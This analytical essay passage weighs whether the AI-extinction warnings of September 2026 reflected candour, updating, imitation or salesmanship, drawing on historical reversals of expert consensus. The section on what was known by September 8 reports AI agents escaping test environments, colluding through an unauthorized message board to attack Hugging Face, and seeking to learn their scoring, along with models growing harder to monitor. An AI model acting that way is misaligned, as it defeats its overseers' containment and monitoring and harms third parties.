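Articles with a clear result were about as likely to overturn the practice they tested as to confirm it. This doesn't mean that half of medicine is wrong, because researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody already doubts, and editors at a leading journal may prefer surprising results. But doctors had used all 146 of the failed practices with some confidence, which suggests that expert agreement is much less reliable when nobody has tested the belief directly. That is a reason to be cautious about both reassuring and alarming views of AI risk.

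### Whether fields change through deaths

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they change their minds. In this report's terms, he thought reversals in science are mostly composition effects. Researchers have tested this claim several times. In 1978, for example, David Hull and colleagues found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in whether British scientists accepted Darwin's theory of evolution.

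Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a weaker version of Planck's idea on ordinary research. They identified 452 leading life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive. They estimated the effect of a death by subtracting the change in the second group from the change in the first.

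| Papers published in the subfield by | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| **People who had written papers with the dead scientist** | −20.7% |
| **Everyone else** | +8.6% |
| **All authors together** | +5.2% (could be chance) |

Newcomers from other fields accounted for the growth. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they preferred not to challenge such eminent scientists, not because those scientists kept them out by controlling money or journals.

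Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and deaths can't explain changes of opinion about AI that took months. But their study shows that eminent people can affect which ideas others are willing to pursue, even without trying to. An expert community can therefore look more united than it would if its most admired member retired.

### What researchers don't say about their own mistakes

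Scientists also change their minds without saying so publicly. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, asked 316 scientists, many of them psychologists, whether they had ever lost confidence in one of their own published findings. Forty-four percent said yes, but the change of mind was on public record in only 17 percent of those cases.

The survey asked people who had kept quiet for their reasons and allowed more than one. The most common reason, given by 68 percent, was that they didn't feel sure enough. Almost half thought that nobody had paid much attention to the finding. A third worried about hurting their coauthors' feelings, and about a quarter worried about how others would see them. Rohrer and colleagues recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists, so the percentages don't represent scientists in general. People who had lost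 confidence in a finding may have been more interested in taking part.

Still, the results suggest that private opinion can move well before public opinion does. An AI expert who publicly reverses position probably had doubts beforehand that outsiders never saw, so the date of the announcement is a poor guide to what caused the change. Also, if experts who lose confidence in a popular view keep quiet while those who lose confidence in an unpopular one speak up, outsiders will see movement only toward the popular view.

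### Measuring consensus from citations

Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman looked for signs of agreement in the pattern of citations in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010). Scientists who disagree tend to form camps that mostly cite their own members, and as they come to agree, the camps become less distinct. A common way to measure this is modularity:

modularity = share of citations within camps − share expected if citations ignored camps.

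Suppose a field has two camps of equal size. If citations ignored the camps, half of them would stay within a camp. If 90 percent do, modularity is 0.4. If the figure later falls to 55 percent, modularity is 0.05 and the division has almost disappeared. The method gave sensible results for conclusions that scientists now consider settled, such as that smoking causes cancer and coffee does not.

The measure doesn't require anyone to judge the science, but critics pointed out an important weakness. It treats critical and supportive citations the same way, so two camps that constantly argue with each other may look united. Shwed and Bearman's reply, *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, summarized three patterns they had found. Climate research moved in a spiral, with answers quickly leading to new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s moved in a circle, returning to old questions. Research on vaccines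 and autism was flat, because scientists already agreed and were answering outside critics.

The distinction between spirals and circles could help in judging reversals on AI risk. If researchers who worry about losing control of AI and those who don't are still making the same arguments as in 2015, a sudden change in their opinions is harder to explain by new evidence. The measure itself would be hard to apply, because much of the debate is in blog posts, interviews and company reports, which have few formal citations.

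### Which signs separated good reversals from bad

| | Plate tectonics | Ulcers | Opioids | Hormones, 2002 | Hormones, reappraisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time for most of the change** | About 5 years | About 10 years | 10 to 20 years | Months | About 20 years |
| **Who moved first** | Specialists in magnetism and the sea floor | A pathologist and a junior doctor | Pain specialists | The trial's investigators | Menopause specialists |
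| **New data on the exact claim** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, on prevention | Partly |
| **A test the new view could have failed** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not for the timing hypothesis |
| **Effect on sellers** | None | Mostly harmful | Helpful | Harmful | Helpful |
| **Claims stayed within the evidence** | Yes | Mostly | No | No | Not always |
| **How the new view turned out** | Right | Right | Wrong | Right on prevention | Right on severe symptoms, disputed on long-term use |

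Speed didn't separate the good reversals from the bad. Doctors stopped prescribing hormones for prevention within months and were right to, while the mistaken belief about opioids spread over many years. Knowing that specialists had moved first didn't help much either, because they also moved first in the opioid case.

Two signs distinguished the successful cases more reliably. Somebody had collected new data on the claim itself, and the data could have contradicted it. The sea floor might have had no matching magnetic stripes, and the ulcers might have returned despite the antibiotics. Nobody who cited the 1980 letter had run a comparable test on patients with chronic pain.

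The other useful sign was whether the claim kept the same scope as it spread. "Rare among hospital patients" became "no risk", and a result about women with an average age of 63 became a warning to women of 50. Checking for this can reveal an exaggeration even when the original finding is sound, as it was in 2002. An outsider can do it without technical knowledge by comparing what a study measured with what people say about it.

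Commercial interests helped in judging whether a new view was right, but they didn't settle the question. Sellers benefited from the false view of opioids, but they also benefit from the milder view of hormones, which is at least partly right. Commercial interests were more informative when the experts' new view hurt sellers, as it did with ulcers.

These comparisons rest on a few cases that are famous partly because of how they ended. People remember Wegener because he was right about the continents, and have forgotten most of the lone scientists who were wrong. If 5 of every 100 challenges to a consensus were correct, and historians wrote about all 5 but only one of the other 95, challengers would appear to be right 83 percent of the time. A decisive experiment is also easier to recognize once the answer is known. In 1967 competent geologists could still doubt that the magnetic stripes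 were enough evidence.

AI risk has no equivalent yet of the magnetic stripes or the antibiotic trials. Researchers can test narrower claims, such as whether a model evades a monitor in a simulation, but nobody can run a randomized trial of whether advanced AI causes extinction. Outsiders are in a position more like that of 1955 in the debate over continental drift, when only a few specialists could interpret the suggestive measurements that existed. Most geologists were wrong to resist the new idea at that stage, while doctors who resisted the new idea about opioids were right, though they also had no decisive trial to point to. In both cases an outsider could have asked whether the people promoting the new view had said which measurement would prove them wrong. Vine and Matthews had named one three years before the stripes convinced their colleagues.

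## Applying the tests to the warnings of September 2026

Unlike Vine and Matthews, most of the people who warned about extinction in September 2026 didn't say which measurement would prove them wrong. But they spoke publicly, within a few weeks of one another, and some had spoken before, so an outsider can still run the checks in order.

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X late on Tuesday, September 8. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and more recently at Anthropic. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the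 safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, but didn't call it fake.

Evan Hubinger agreed with him that night. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction could come "in the next few years". Alex Turner soon posted that he had left Google DeepMind in June over similar concerns, as Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* reports.

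On September 9, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, said in a video later that month that the chance of extinction was at least 10 percent. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that the video was one of several insider testimonials the nonprofit Palisade Research had collected.

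### Old beliefs and new ones

| | Said in autumn 2026 | Earlier position | Did the belief change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coxon** | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade (no probability) | Had never spoken publicly about his fears | Probably, over the summer |
| **Hubinger** | More than 10% chance of extinction within a decade | Already led research on the problem; news coverage gave no earlier figure | On the pace of progress; unclear on extinction |
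| **Christiano** | 15% chance of catastrophic loss of control within three years | In 2023, a 15% chance that AI built by humans takes over, with no date | Yes, on timing |
| **Turner** | One in three chance of a takeover, later of AI killing humanity | Left DeepMind in June | Unclear |
| **Nanda** | At least a 10% chance of extinction | News coverage gave no earlier figure | Unclear |
| **Hinton** | 10 to 20% chance of extinction | The same range in late 2024 | No |

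Christiano is the only one of the six who plainly reported a new belief. He wrote that he "now" saw a meaningful risk of losing control in the very near term. His 2023 estimate of 15 percent comes from *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, which also lists 22 percent for an AI takeover of any kind. His later estimate is also 15 percent, but it covers only three years. If, for illustration, he expected in 2023 that a third of the risk would fall before late 2029, his estimate for that period would have tripled, from 5 to 15 percent. A rational forecaster should experience a rise that large at most one time in three, so the revision is substantial but not suspicious.

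His change of view was also smaller than it sounded. Semafor introduced him as a longstanding believer in gradual progress, but Fortune (2023) reported that he was already describing "the most likely way we die" in an interview in May 2023. Readers of his statement disagreed about what he had believed before. One remembered him as the leading advocate of the view that alignment was fairly manageable, while another quoted a 2016 essay in which he was "extremely unhappy" about the risk.

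Coxon left no earlier public record. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* notes that his resignation was his first post on X. His career provides some evidence of his earlier views. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop*, so he took the job around May. Joining is hard to explain if he already thought the company was gambling with everyone's lives, unless he hoped to improve it from within. He told Axios that he finally quit because of the combination of competitive pressure and models that were getting harder to monitor.

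Hubinger's figure would not have surprised people who followed the field. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023) put the average estimate among people working on alignment at about 30 percent. Nolan compares Hubinger's number with the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the typical researcher gave a 10 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment through loss of control. But the survey question set no date, so Hubinger's "more than 10 percent within a decade" is a stronger claim than it appears in that comparison. Hubinger did report one change. Gaydio, a British radio station, quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low but that AI's improvement of AI "is happening faster than we thought".

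Turner gave the same odds for two different outcomes. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* reports that in a Guardian essay on September 14 he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, without a date. On October 23 he gave that chance for AI killing humanity within ten years. The second claim is stronger, because people could survive an AI takeover. He called his estimate an intuitive judgment. Hinton was blunter about such figures, including his own, telling CNN that people who give them are "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

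Surveys can't yet show whether the wider field changed its views. The spring 2026 waves of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel would make a good "before" measurement if the panel answers the same questions again. The survey of researchers that Sandle reported in November came after the warnings, but it has no earlier round to compare it with.

Alarm inside the leading AI companies seems to have been widespread before September. In July, employees of these companies published a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. It had about 1,337 signatures, according to the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. A year earlier, *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) had urged worried staff to speak out, arguing that many of them already thought the race unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment. Much of what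 reached the public in September was therefore an old belief that few people outside the field had heard.

Some people really had changed their minds. On the day of Coxon's resignation, the software writer Fernando Borretti published *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), an essay about going from optimism to extreme concern. The essay takes one topic at a time and begins each with what Borretti used to believe and why. None of the company insiders gave as full an account.

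### What was known by September 8

| When it became public | What people learned | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **July** | OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Direct |
| **Summer** | Models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken out of their test environments | Direct |
| **August** | METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Direct |
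| **Early September** | An earlier incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, and signs that its new model was harder to monitor | Direct |
| **September 6 or 7** | A warning by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the world was unprepared | Opinion from an insider |
| **September 8** | OpenAI's AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem | Indirect |

OpenAI and Anthropic made their disclosures about a week apart, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Meta's case appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. The early September items come from *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly roundup by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He judged that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was still monitorable, but substantially less so than its predecessor.

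METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, contains the most useful detail. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation would score them.

That finding closely matches one of Christiano's reasons. He wrote that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, and that researchers had long thought this could in theory lead agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks. After the summer's incidents, he no longer considered it just a theory. His other reason was that AI might soon automate AI research and set off a very rapid acceleration. He estimated that full automation was several months to several years away. Both reasons are specific,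 and the evidence for the first was new when he wrote.

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the incidents justify a much narrower worry. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he attributes the danger to one unusual kind of system, an agent with hacking tools, weakened safeguards and days to work without supervision. He notes that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of ordinary coding agents and found no severe incidents. If he is right, companies could avoid most of the danger by not building such agents. His argument is a good reason not to generalize from the Hugging Face attack to every AI product. It is less reassuring about the future, because companies are trying to build agents that work longer with less supervision, and somebody will eventually give one a careless or malicious instruction.

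The incidents also fell short of the event that skeptics had named in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, which required an AI to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Escaping a test and breaking into another company's computers is a step towards that event, but it does not meet all three conditions. Only the skeptics had expected a finding that met them to raise their median.

Most of those who spoke up in September were already working on AI safety. If the incidents had mainly changed beliefs, we would expect skeptics to have moved most, but Yann LeCun still called an AI catastrophe far less likely than a nuclear one. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, became more worried about cyberattacks but still thought complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. This suggests that the incidents did more to get already worried experts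 to speak up than to worry the others.

#### Evidence that came later

In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which led the *AI 2027* forecasters to bring their dates forward. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had doubled relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed the doubling mostly to AI's help. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

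Nobody outside the companies could have used this assessment in September, so it can't count among the public reasons for the warnings. But it does help check Hubinger's statement that AI was improving AI faster than people at Anthropic had expected, which the public had little means of checking at the time. Two months later, an outside evaluator found a large acceleration that the company's August report had understated. This makes it more likely that insiders were responding to real information about the pace of progress rather than repeating one another's excitement.

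The assessment is weaker evidence about danger because METR did not measure how likely people are to lose control of AI, though faster progress does leave less time to solve alignment. Outsiders also can't examine much of the basis for the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said publishing it could speed up other developers.

### Who followed whom

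Hubinger and Marks replied to Coxon within hours, which is much too fast for a considered change of mind about extinction, so they almost certainly held their views already. If they imitated Coxon, it was only in speaking out. Christiano probably didn't imitate him even in that way, because an organization doesn't usually choose a board member and clear a statement overnight. Turner had resigned three months earlier, so the resignation wasn't an imitation of Coxon either.

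Imitation could still have shaped the speakers' beliefs over a longer period, because they move in overlapping professional circles. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) says that Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and he wrote an influential safety paper in 2016 with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Turner and Nanda both worked at DeepMind. If the errors of Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Christiano, Turner and Nanda had a correlation of 0.4, an invented figure, their six opinions would provide as much evidence as two independent ones.

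Lambert gives a less flattering account of these circles. He thinks Coxon is sincere but that people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgment. He also admits that many of them bet on AI early and have been "right again and again" about what it would be able to do. Unlike them, he doubts that AI's work on AI will cause an explosion in progress, because he expects AI to keep improving very unevenly and people and organizations to remain bottlenecks. Newport offers a similar but harsher explanation, guessing that a belief in salvation through technology drives the companies' leaders.

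A shared ideology would explain why so many insiders hold similar views, but not why the alarm rose in 2026, since the ideology is much older. Agreement among researchers in different places isn't independent confirmation, because most of them have read the same arguments. Someone like Lambert is a useful witness because he follows the technical work closely from outside the companies, and he was not persuaded about extinction.

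#### Why this resignation spread

Others had made Coxon's argument before. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the audiences for their posts.

| Resignation | Views |
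|---|---|
| **Leike, May 2024** | 6.1 million |
| **Sharma, February 2026** | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| **Coxon, September 2026** | More than 100 million within days |

The evidence can't have grown a hundredfold between February and September. Lichtenberg credits public anger about data centers, which turned into majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 77 percent of respondents in one poll were worried about higher electricity prices. He also suggests an availability cascade. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) adds that the Hugging Face attack had given people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

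Coxon also had help publicizing his post. Lambert says Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and suspects he asked safety groups to spread the word. Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert calls this opportunistic coordination with the media, not a political campaign, and thinks nobody involved expected such a response.

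This suggests that imitation was strong among the audience. It is weak evidence about whether the experts imitated others, and the number of views is no evidence about AI. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one.

### What the speakers stood to gain or lose

Coxon's resignation comes closest to a costly signal. Anthropic employees' shares start to vest after six months, and he left after four. The company was then weeks away from a share offering that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. He told Axios that leaving when he did meant he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Other researchers had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably kept their shares.

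He still owned equity in OpenAI, so in principle he could have profited from hurting a rival. But he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic. He also gained a huge audience and gave many interviews, although he said he was leaving the industry. Someone who didn't believe the warning would have been very unlikely to leave the industry for that attention.

Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, but he gave outsiders little other evidence. Forlini quotes the journalists Taylor Lorenz and Ian Krietzberg, who complained that Coxon offered no proof and revealed nothing that wasn't already public. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but feared that it would have to. Outsiders therefore learn that someone with inside experience was worried enough to leave, but not what he saw that others haven't.

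Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as "fear marketing" before the share sale, while others saw a communications disaster. His statement that "we do not yet have a plan" is hard to explain as a pitch to investors, even if a company might benefit from a reputation for building something powerful. But he also said that Anthropic was trying its best, which fits the company's image as the careful developer. On balance, his post looks more like candor than marketing, but the share sale makes it harder to be sure.

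Christiano had mixed incentives. He told readers that he held no OpenAI equity, but he was joining OpenAI's board. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement presented him as "an independent voice", so the company could gain credibility from his concern. One critic said that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to act with low integrity in the past. Others thought that he had to write more mildly because he was a director. If they are right, his alarm deserves slightly more weight.

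Turner's stated reasons changed. In July he wrote that he had left DeepMind after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that placed no limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In September he emphasized concerns like Coxon's. People often leave a job for several reasons, but an outsider who heard only the September version would have taken his departure as stronger evidence of extinction risk than it was. Nanda's warning is harder to explain as strategy. He still worked for Google, which had been publicly traded for more than twenty years, and calling the risk from the industry's products "ridiculously high" did not obviously benefit his employer.

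The companies' conduct was mixed. Nolan reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents. But OpenAI started training a much more powerful model on August 28, and Gaydio cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release. Later in September, Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI held back one of its models. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, said the companies' idea of pacing was "don't speed up a lot", and that they exaggerated how much they needed one another's agreement before slowing down.

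### Reports of private fear

The marketing theory would be hard to defend if staff were just as frightened when no customers or investors were listening. Coxon and Marks both said they were, and Marks added that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Axios wrote that it had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and that they sounded "increasingly spooked". The word "increasingly" suggests that private views had moved as well as public ones.

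On November 24, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, which reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

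These reports make it less likely that the September warnings were invented for the share sale, especially since the last one appeared after Anthropic went public. But the employees who talked to journalists chose to do so, and "many" could mean a small share of several thousand people. A story about secret models too powerful to release also makes the companies look good, whatever the motives of the people who told it.

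Marks's remark about seniority is ambiguous too. Senior people see more of the evidence, but they have also spent longer in the culture Lambert describes.

### Weighing the observations

The likelihood ratios in this table are rough judgments. "Candor" means the speaker changed their public position to match a belief they already held, because speaking had become easier or more urgent. "Salesmanship" means the speaker changed their public position for commercial gain.

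| Observation | What it favors | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity** | Sincere belief over salesmanship | About 10 to 1, for Coxon only |
| **Coxon had joined Anthropic four months earlier** | Updating over candor | 3 to 1, for Coxon only |
| **Christiano reported a change, with specific reasons and dated estimates** | Updating over candor | 4 to 1, for Christiano only |
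| **Hubinger's and Hinton's figures resemble those of earlier years** | Candor over updating | 4 to 1 |
| **Hubinger and Marks replied within hours** | Candor over updating | 3 to 1 |
| **The summer's incidents bore directly on loss of control** | Updating over imitation | 2 to 1 |
| **Well-informed skeptics barely moved on extinction** | Candor over updating | 2 to 1 |
| **The speakers shared employers and colleagues** | Imitation over updating | 1.5 to 1 |
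| **Anthropic was about to sell shares** | Salesmanship over candor | 1.5 to 1 |
| **Nanda and Turner, who worked elsewhere, gave similar or higher estimates** | Sincere belief over salesmanship | 2 to 1 |
| **METR later confirmed that progress had accelerated** | Updating over imitation, on pace only | 3 to 1 |
| **Staff reportedly voiced the same fears in private** | Sincere belief over salesmanship | 2 to 1 |
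| **More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post** | Nothing about the experts | 1 to 1 |

Multiplying the ratios would exaggerate the result because several rows concern different people and others overlap. For example, Hubinger's quick reply and his use of a familiar figure are both signs that he already held his view.

Candor is the most likely main cause of the September statements as a group, at about 50 percent, followed by updating on the evidence of 2026 at about 35 percent, imitation at 10 percent and salesmanship at 5 percent. The first two figures could easily be wrong by 15 points in either direction, partly because the summer's incidents could have both changed people's beliefs and made it easier to voice beliefs they had held for years. For Christiano alone, updating is the best explanation, at perhaps 75 percent, and he mainly updated his view of how soon the danger might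 come. Coxon probably updated as well, but the estimate for him is closer to 60 percent because there is no earlier record to compare.
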